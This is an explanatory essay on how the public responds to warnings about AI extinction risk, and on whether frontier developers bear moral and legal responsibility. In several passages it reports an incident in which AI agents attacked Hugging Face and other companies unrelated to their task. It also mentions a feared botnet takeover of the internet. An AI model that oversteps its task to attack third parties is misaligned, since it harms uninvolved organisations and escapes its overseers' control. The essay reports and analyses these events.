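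Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The size of this shift depends heavily on the wide bands that people had to choose from, and the mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. People also became somewhat more confident in their estimates, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

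Newcomers moved most:

| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not shift more just because they started lower. The most likely explanation is that people who knew the subject had already heard the arguments. The 20% in the last row represents two people in a group of ten, too few to establish a reversal.

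This unusual audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and before anyone spoke, their median estimate was already about ten times the AI researchers' 5%. Part of that gap comes from the question, because Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", a condition missing from the researchers' survey. The global priority question used the wording of the 2023 extinction statement. When a different team put the same wording to Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed, less than half the share in the lecture hall.

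The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The survey is decent evidence that an hour with a skilled advocate moves some interested people's answers upwards, but it can't show how the talk would affect people who would never have chosen to attend.

AI Impacts got a much weaker response from the general public, with about 570 participants over several rounds. When people read arguments for AI risk together with counterarguments, they lowered their estimate of existential risk more often than they raised it. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by only 1.3% on average. The organisation describes the poll as "small and scrappy", so these numbers are rough. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments but still moved up, though there an author of the book was on stage to answer each one.

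More dramatic results tend to come from weaker methods. In a pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% said that their concern had increased. It is easy to report a change when the material has an obvious purpose, so measuring their concern before and after would have been a better test.

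### Whether human-like language makes a difference

Critics of AI coverage often say that writers who describe a model as thinking, wanting or deciding lead readers to overestimate it and to fear it for the wrong reasons. Most of the experiment by Hou and colleagues tested this idea, with 718 people who did not read the Doomsday packet. They read articles about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films on Netflix. Half of the packets used human-like language. For instance, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the other.

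The difference in wording had little or no effect. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control, safety testing and AI's impact on society. The evidence was inconclusive on the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers. The researchers concluded that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

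The researchers chose neutral explanatory articles, however, so that a text's stance would not affect how readers responded to its language. They did not compare the same warning with and without human-like verbs. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a sentence about an AI system that "schemes" against its makers frightens people more than one about a system that produces harmful outputs. It also leaves open what years of such language might do, because the participants live in a country where people already talk about chatbots this way, and one more article adds little to what they have already heard.

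There was a hint of an effect in the other direction. After reading the Doomsday packet, people used more human-like language when describing a chatbot conversation. The paper calls the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor is 2.671, and elsewhere the paper calls a slightly larger factor weak.

### Company chiefs or a real incident

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, compares two ways of making catastrophe plausible. The firm ran dial tests, in which listeners turn a dial up or down to show how they are reacting from moment to moment, in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The tests took place on two days in July 2026 and two in August.

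The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. While Engagious was rewriting the script, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident came to light, so in August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The risks had looked like conjecture in July but now looked like "science fiction becoming science reality".

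This is unsurprising, since listeners who hear a warning from a chief executive have to trust someone they may dislike and who profits from the product. But the tests are weak evidence. Focus groups are small, and Engagious did not say how many people took part, publish the dial scores, or name whoever commissioned the work. Nobody randomly assigned participants to one script or the other. The August script also changed in other ways. It included an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not accept about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped.

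The firm was also looking for a story that would win support for safety rules, and its summary reads that way. It reports that participants did not believe the opposing script, which promised great advances in health, food production and the economy. But there are better arguments for optimism than that script. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* put real quotations about AI to American voters. Sweeping praise did worse than calls for caution, but 38% agreed with a passage in which Altman predicts "enormous" gains from faster scientific progress, and only 18% disagreed.

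Better-controlled experiments support the idea that concrete stories raise concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it more than those with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. An extinction scenario is at a disadvantage here because it affects everyone and so has no identifiable victim.

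Making a danger feel close doesn't reliably change what people want done about it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments on subjects other than AI risk. One was about cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and the other was about cyberattacks against satellites (894 people). Some participants used an AI system to write a story about their own life in the scenario, which might describe a 14-month wait for a specialist. Others read a story by an expert or used the same system to write about something unrelated.

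Writing the personal story made both risks feel closer than reading the expert's did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). The effect on policy views was much less consistent. Compared with the expert's story, the personal story raised support for action by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with unrelated writing, its effect on science funding was too small to distinguish from chance. The science funding effect came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject, much as at Harvard. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because Americans are less polarised about them. If that's the reason, a vivid AI incident may change policy views less as the parties take sides.

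### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. These choices give each message a score relative to the others.

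Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

The researchers offer three explanations from psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and a parent can relate to a story about a chatbot and a suicidal teenager but not to one about superintelligence. The researchers acknowledge that they took these ideas from work on other subjects and did not test them on AI.

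A message that comes last in a forced ranking may still have an effect, because a respondent who found all 18 messages alarming would still have had to pick the least compelling of each four. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction, and a single message can change a theme's average considerably. One message about AI as "a good therapist" lowered the average for the mental health theme, which without it scored about zero, the middle of the scale. Respondents were also judging what would move them to act, which people often get wrong.

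The paper comes from people who work on campaigns and policy, including two at the Seismic Foundation, and it recommends a strategy that the result supports. They think the extinction risk is real. They hope public anger about jobs and chatbots will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe, but they admit it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

A British experiment produced a similar result. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had proposed studies in Britain and the United States, with eight versions of the material in each, in its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a newcomer to AI safety, reports that the organisation ran the British trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026. After people had read about different harms from AI, extinction moved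 them least, scoring 14 out of 100. The trial is stronger evidence than the American ranking because it used random assignment and the researchers registered their plan in advance. The agreement between two countries and two methods adds some support to the finding.

These findings are compatible with those from Hou and colleagues and from Harvard, which were mostly about beliefs. Reading about catastrophe can make people view AI more negatively without giving them any reason to think a petition would help. Such reading did not distract people from AI's present harms in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

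Some campaigners have already changed their approach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were paying online video creators, some of whose videos were about AI systems misbehaving rather than extinction. One group, ControlAI, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, but 1.8 million for a single sponsored episode of the popular science show *SciShow*. View counts don't show whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

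Both rankings date from before July 2026. One obstacle Trippenbach and colleagues described was that nothing like an AI takeover had ever happened, so people had to take the possibility on faith. If the August focus groups are any guide, the summer's incidents have made a takeover easier to believe in, and extinction messages might do better in a new test. People's reluctance to think about their own death would still work against those messages.

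## The argument that AI developers are responsible for future harm

People can believe that AI might kill everyone without blaming anybody, much as they might worry about an asteroid. Coxon's resignation post did blame somebody. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic by name of acting irresponsibly, and he did so before anyone had died. Spelled out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The people who run frontier developers, and many who work there, believe that what they are building has a serious chance of killing everyone.
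2. They go on building it.
3. Almost none of the people who would die have agreed to take that chance, and they cannot opt out.
4. Exposing people to a serious chance of death without their agreement is wrong unless there is a very good justification.
5. The developers have no such justification.
6. So they are acting wrongly today, whether or not the catastrophe ever happens.

People who make the argument in public tend to skip the claim about justification, which is the part their opponents dispute most.

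According to this argument, developers who risk causing harm do something wrong even if the harm never happens, just as a drunk driver does wrong even if he gets home safely. Waiting for the harm before assigning blame would be pointless in the case of extinction, because neither the developers nor anyone who could blame them would be alive.

The argument also rests on what developers believe, so it could succeed even if the true risk were tiny. Someone who thinks the warnings are science fiction can consistently criticize people who believe them and carry on regardless. The evidence about belief is good for some people and patchy for others. Hubinger put the risk above 10%, and Marks wrote that concern rises with seniority. But Coxon's thread, which Revkin reproduced, also says that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If so, their fault is carelessness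 rather than going ahead despite seeing the danger.

### Four accusations in one

The Model Penal Code, which has shaped the criminal law of many American states, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Coxon's phrase "hubristic gamble" fits that definition well. Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in September 2025, called the company's actions reckless. Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, treated Coxon's departure as itself evidence of the danger. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his remark that most "tech geeks" don't resign over the possibility that their technology could end humanity. Because the risk must be unjustifiable, nobody can settle the charge of recklessness without examining the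 developers' reasons for taking it.

The charge about consent is that AI companies should not decide for everyone whether to take the risk. Coxon wrote that the gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", an office chat program. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared the companies to people playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth without permission. A person can make this complaint and still think the gamble is a good bet, just as a patient can object to an operation done without consent even if it worked.

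The charge of complicity is directed at individuals. Coxon's last post asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", and Reichstadter addressed Anthropic's employees as well as its managers. Former staff make a milder version of the charge when they explain why they left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

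Legal liability differs from other kinds of responsibility because it usually requires a victim with a measurable loss. It also doesn't always require wrongdoing. Someone who keeps a tiger, for example, generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if they took careful precautions. Members of Congress took up this idea of liability without fault in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had attacked companies unrelated to their tasks.

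### What one company's exit would change

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive and a 90% chance of killing nobody. The expected number of deaths is then 820 million. The actual number would be either zero or 8.2 billion, but the average is useful for comparing choices.

It is tempting to charge each company with the whole 820 million. But if one company closed, the others would carry on, and perhaps the risk would fall only to 9.9%. Expected deaths would then be 811.8 million, so the exit would save 8.2 million. Other guesses about what the rivals would do give very different answers:

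| Risk if the company leaves | Expected deaths | Effect of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 738 million | 82 million fewer |
| 9.9% | 811.8 million | 8.2 million fewer |
| 10% | 820 million | None |
| 10.1% | 828.2 million | 8.2 million more |

Even a saving of 8.2 million lives is close to the population of New York City, so being only one company among several is a poor excuse on its own. But a company that considers itself unusually careful will believe the last row describes it. Nobody can measure a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in a number that is itself a guess, so the calculation can't show whether the company is right.

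If a company with 4,000 employees were responsible for 8.2 million expected deaths, each employee's equal share would be 2,050. But one resignation normally changes the total by far less than that, because the company would hire someone else. Coxon's resignation may be an exception because of the argument it started.

The objection about consent concerns the risk that a company itself imposes, whatever its rivals would do, so it doesn't depend on this calculation. If five companies each have a 2% chance of building the fatal system, each exposes everybody to a 2% chance of being killed by its system, even if a competitor would have taken its place. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient without permission can't defend it by pointing out that a colleague would have done the same.

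The consent objection needs a threshold, because everyone who drives a car puts strangers at some risk without asking them, and a rule against all such risks would forbid most of ordinary life. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace dangers, treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year as the most that industry should normally impose on a member of the public. A 2% chance of death spread over ten years is about 1 in 500 per year, or twenty times that limit. A developer who thinks the risk is 10% therefore can't reject the objection by saying that everybody takes risks, though one who honestly thinks it is one in a million can reject it.

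Defining consent is harder. Nobody can ask all 8.2 billion people, and even if somebody could, a single refusal would be a veto. The realistic substitute is permission from governments, under rules that voters can change. Permission from the American government alone would still leave out most of humanity, since Congress doesn't answer to people in Indonesia or Nigeria.

### How the companies answer

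Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given the fullest reply of any head of a frontier developer, in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast "is reckless". He therefore accepts that building AI can be reckless but says this depends on how fast it is built, whereas Coxon had written that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

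Amodei said he had become convinced that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down because AI had started to speed up the development of its next generation and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others.

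In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argued that the odds of a bad outcome from AI depend on how developers build it, contrary to the popular image of rolling dice with fixed odds. He wrote that a model's safeguards determine whether terrorists can misuse it, and that the risk of losing control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A careful company could therefore make everyone safer than if it had never existed, partly by showing others what is possible, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He considered a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

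This is a real answer to the claim that developers have no justification. If a company's presence lowers the total risk, it benefits people, though they never asked for it. But the promise to stop sets a very low bar for carrying on. Believing that AI can be built safely is much easier than knowing how to do it, and a pilot who believes that a safe landing is possible should probably still not take off without knowing how to land. By Hubinger's account, Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

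Many employees gave a different answer before either essay appeared. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Nolan put the number above 1,300 by September. The signatories warn that AI may soon improve faster than anyone can understand or control it, and that competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down together.

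The letter moves the blame from people to their circumstances. That is fair for a junior engineer, who cannot slow down a company, let alone an industry. It is less convincing for some of the best-known signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who have considerable influence over how fast their companies move. The letter also commits nobody to anything. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines seems to have noticed this, because he added a comment urging the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

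The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepted much of Amodei's description of the race but objected to letting someone in Amodei's position set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan reported that the sale could value the company at close to $2 trillion. The objection holds even if Amodei is completely sincere, because a person with that much at stake is badly placed to judge whether his own gamble is justified.

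### Whether someone worse would build it anyway

Coxon named this as the reason people at Anthropic carry on, and Marks said something similar, citing commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The standard test case in philosophy comes from Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In it, a chemist named George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and the strain of supporting the family falls on his wife and affects their small children. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he turns the job down, it will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research more enthusiastically.

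If only results matter, George should take the job, because his family gets an income and the weapons are developed more slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself, and treats his deepest convictions as one more item to add up. George may have good reason to refuse, even though the research will go faster without him. The obvious reply is that he would be protecting his conscience at the expense of the people those weapons might kill.

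George's situation resembles that of a researcher deciding whether to join an AI company, because there is one post, and if George fills it, the enthusiast does not. It is much less like the decision to found or run a company. When Anthropic's founders started it in 2021, they added a competitor to OpenAI rather than replacing it. Amodei concedes in the November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field", whereas George would not accelerate the research, and the reason for hiring him is that he would work slowly.

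Every company in the race can excuse itself by saying that its rivals would keep building if it stopped. Anthropic can point to OpenAI, American companies can point to China, and Chinese companies can point back. They might all be right, and the result would still be a race that none of them would have chosen. The excuse is therefore a better reason for an agreement than for continuing. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in September 2025, asked the company to promise that it would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies did the same. A company that keeps building only because of its rivals would lose little by making such a promise, if it could check whether they were keeping theirs.

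Coxon himself sets a stricter standard, writing that trying to solve alignment in a hurry should require "extraordinary confidence" that no better course is available. On that view, developers bear the burden of proof and cannot meet it with a guess about what rivals would do.

### The cost of waiting

Amodei's case for AI's benefits is partly personal. In the September essay, he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, delaying AI would also cause the deaths of people who haven't consented to the delay.

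About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If safe AI prevented all of these deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, delaying it by a year would result in 60 million more deaths, or about 0.73% of the people alive. The delay would still save lives on balance if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.73 percentage points. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of about 0.07 points would be enough.

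Amodei expects much more than that from a delay. He wrote that even an extra year or two, if companies spent it on alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk". The benefits are therefore a good reason to build advanced AI eventually, but a poor reason to build it as fast as possible. Amodei's essays are consistent with this, since he wants to slow down without stopping, but they are harder to reconcile with how the industry has behaved. Nolan reported that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, while it was still dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack.

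The sum counts only people alive today and treats each death as equally bad. Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes a case for more haste. It compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ordinary ageing and death, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. In the paper's models, if success means very long and healthy lives, accepting even a high chance of catastrophe is often better for people now living. Including future generations strongly favours caution, because extinction would prevent all of their lives and a few years' delay would not.

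The surgery comparison is awkward, though, because surgeons ask for consent first. A patient with a fatal illness may refuse an operation that every doctor recommends, and many people would presumably rather live out a normal lifespan than have a company risk it on their behalf.

### Changing a company from the inside

Someone who accepts that the race is dangerous might still argue that taking part in it is the best way to reduce the danger. This argument has some merit. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon attracted attention largely because he still worked at Anthropic, and the company's willingness to let in outside evaluators matters more than the same proposal from an academic would. In the November essay, Amodei says that when new recruits joined because of a particular safety practice, he told them to tell the companies they had turned down. Almost every time, he says, those companies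 then became more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for one company to influence others, though the evidence is Amodei's own account of his success.

A large part of the case for leading the industry is that it brings influence in Washington, which a responsible company can use to get strong laws. Anthropic's lobbying casts some doubt on this. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it might make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Hashim, who edits a newsletter on AI policy, is a critic who wants tough regulation, but Anthropic says it does too. In this case, the company had influence and appears to have used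 it to promote a modest bill.

A month later Amodei published a more demanding outline that included outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits on AI systems that build their successors. Lawmakers will learn more from what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for next than from either document.

The reply is also impossible to verify, even when the person giving it has behaved well. Anyone who stays can say that things would have been worse if they had left. The reply is more credible from people who have said in advance what would make them leave.

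### Many hands, or none

Training a frontier model takes thousands of people. Most of them do jobs like cleaning data or keeping the chips running, and never make a decision that seems to risk anyone's life. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. People tend to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and blaming the organisation can mean that no individual is held responsible. Thompson rejected both approaches and proposed judging each person by whether they contributed to the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

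Senior staff at Anthropic have little excuse under that test. If Coxon is right that they understand the stakes well, they can't claim ignorance. They also aren't forced to do this work, since people with their skills can find other jobs. An accountant at the same company has a better excuse, having less influence over the outcome and perhaps less understanding of it.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what they intentionally do together, even when no single contribution was necessary. He used the example of the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many planes took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent, but it would be strange to conclude that none of the crews bore any responsibility. Kutz's argument supports Coxon's appeal to individual researchers, though it doesn't settle whether they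 should resign or stay and object.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for some of what learning machines do. Traditionally the manufacturer or operator is held responsible for what a machine does, because they can control it or at least predict it. But a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither of them could have foreseen. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold them responsible for such behaviour, and that the machine can't take responsibility either.

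The attack on Hugging Face looks like an example of a gap in responsibility. By Amodei's description, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. But developers are still responsible for the decision to run the system, even if there is a gap over the particular act. Similarly, people who release an animal they know to be unpredictable are responsible for releasing it, even though they can't foresee whom it will bite. Frontier developers have said for years that they cannot fully predict or control their models, and Marks wrote in September that researchers have only methods that can "nudge" models towards better behaviour. The gap is therefore much narrower for these developers than for a manufacturer whose product had surprised everyone.

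### Whether admitting the danger makes it better or worse

If developers admit that AI could be dangerous and build it anyway, their admission is evidence of recklessness. A mechanic who says "these brakes will probably fail" and hands over the keys is more to blame than one who never checked. By that standard, the developers who talk most openly about extinction are the most culpable, and a chief executive who sincerely believes the danger is imaginary is guilty of negligence at worst.

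That result should make people suspicious, because it rewards developers for not looking for dangers. It also overlooks how an admission helps everyone else, since politicians and voters can't respond to a danger that companies hide. A tobacco company that suppressed its own research on cancer committed a second wrong besides selling cigarettes. A developer that publishes its fears avoids that second wrong and gives outsiders a chance to stop the developer.

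AI developers who are candid about the risk avoid blame for deceiving people, but are more to blame for continuing their work. Which matters more depends largely on what they do next. Someone who warns of extinction has a reasonable defence if they then support rules that would bind their own company, but almost none if they lobby against such rules. Candour also does not answer the objection about consent, because telling people about a risk is different from getting their agreement to it.

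Another worry is that companies will tell their staff to stop giving honest estimates of the risk if every estimate is used against the person who gave it. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers already soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. American courts face a similar problem with repairs. If a shop fixes a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove fault, because otherwise owners might leave steps broken. Nobody has worked out an equivalent protection for people who say their employer's product might kill everyone.

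### Who would have to pay

Legal liability can't punish anyone for human extinction, because no court, victim or company would be left, but it could be useful for smaller accidents that happen first. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add damages for the risk the company took. Suppose an incident does $1 million of damage but had a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. Under a simple version of the proposal, the company would owe a further $100 million, which would give it a reason to prevent another incident. Courts would have to estimate those odds, and would face the same difficulty as anyone trying to put a number on AI risk.

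In September 2026, US senators were discussing a draft that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, an obligation lawyers call a duty of care, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, presented a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Hugging Face, for example, was a third party because it was neither the developer of the model that attacked it nor a customer using that model.

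The draft SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, combines several of these ideas. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the bill's outline on 19 November, emphasised civil penalties for companies that break the rules and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself". The draft text, published on 2 December, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

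The word "unintended" addresses the case that worried Matthias, because a developer could no longer escape liability simply by showing that nobody told the model to act as it did. Damages under the clause would also go to the victim, whereas civil penalties normally go to the government. But this is a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Much would also depend on details such as whether a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would still have to pay.

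Europe also has a gap in its liability law. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for a replacement. One difficulty is that several companies may have contributed to a harmful system, including the model's developer and the business that built a product on it. Another is that recent incidents happened during testing, before a product was on sale. Europe's updated rules on defective products, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover products that companies have put on the market, including software, and mainly protect individuals. They would therefore probably have been of little use to a company in Hugging Face's position.

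There is little evidence about whom the public would hold liable, and most of it is American. In a September 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter regulation, roughly three-quarters of voters said AI companies should be liable for harm their technology causes. However, the question left out any costs and the person who misused the system. The responsibility rankings from Hou and colleagues covered everyday mishaps, so they don't settle the matter.

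Some people also blame the machine. Lima and colleagues found in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) that participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not believe the agents had minds or that punishment would deter anything. Participants were also unwilling to let the agents own assets, so a victim who won a case against one would have nothing to collect. Pollsters have rarely asked whether people blame developers now for a disaster that hasn't happened, which is the question Coxon's post raises.

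## Arguments that extinction is the wrong thing to worry about

Many people who are angry at AI companies think extinction is too speculative to deserve the attention it gets. In January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues noted that this view was widespread in the press but that hardly anyone had set it out carefully in academic work. They laid out the three arguments they considered most popular as premises and conclusions, and found that none gives a compelling reason to stop worrying about extinction.

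Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk and published the 2023 pause letter. The paper also aims to give a plausible version of each argument rather than match what any one critic wrote. For both reasons, it is worth checking at each step whether a critic would recognise the premise.

### The Distraction Argument

The journal Nature made the Distraction Argument in an editorial in June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement. *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, by Hanna and Bender, argues that policy should stay focused on stopping people from using the technology to hurt others. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell have also made the argument, as has Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs at Meta and agreed with them on little else. The argument became prominent again after Coxon's resignation.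 Ball made it in a headline, and Branko Marcetic wrote in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) that nobody needs to wait for a future catastrophe to see the havoc AI is causing.

Another version of this argument concerns poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy groups in the global North for trying to minimise future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also cites Britain's House of Lords, which told policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of apocalypse distract them from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though the Lords did not rule out catastrophe.

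Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Talk of extinction has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.
2. If talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
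3. So talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today.

They accept that investment rose sharply. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI companies for years, disagrees. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) claims that investors put in billions more every time someone screams that AI will kill us all. Both could be right, since ChatGPT could have started the boom and the warnings could have added to it. Neither side has measured how much the warnings contributed.

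Swoboda and colleagues reply to the point about executives that academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the extinction statement, and that executives dominate policy debates in most industries, usually by playing risks down. This reply was stronger in January 2025 than it is now. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026) reports that six days later executives from most of the big AI companies joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards. Gebru, in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), said that company leaders describe their systems as superintelligent and lobby for "self-policing" to avoid being held liable under existing law. The voluntary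 standards fit that description, but the same alarm also helped produce the liability bills that members of Congress drafted that autumn, which do not fit it.

Neither side has much evidence on whether companies steer discussion towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in February 2024 Google's chief executive called the biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, but that shows how a company reacts to public embarrassment, not what it chooses to talk about. In May 2026 the linguist Emily Bender, Hanna's co-author, described the tactic as "look over here", a way to draw attention away from environmental destruction and labour exploitation, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Swoboda and colleagues counter, with good reason, that frightening voters is a risky way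 to avoid regulation.

Their main example on legislation is California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. A year later he signed a law on catastrophic risks and, in the same weeks, one on companion chatbots, so concern about future risks does not seem to have kept lawmakers from addressing present ones.

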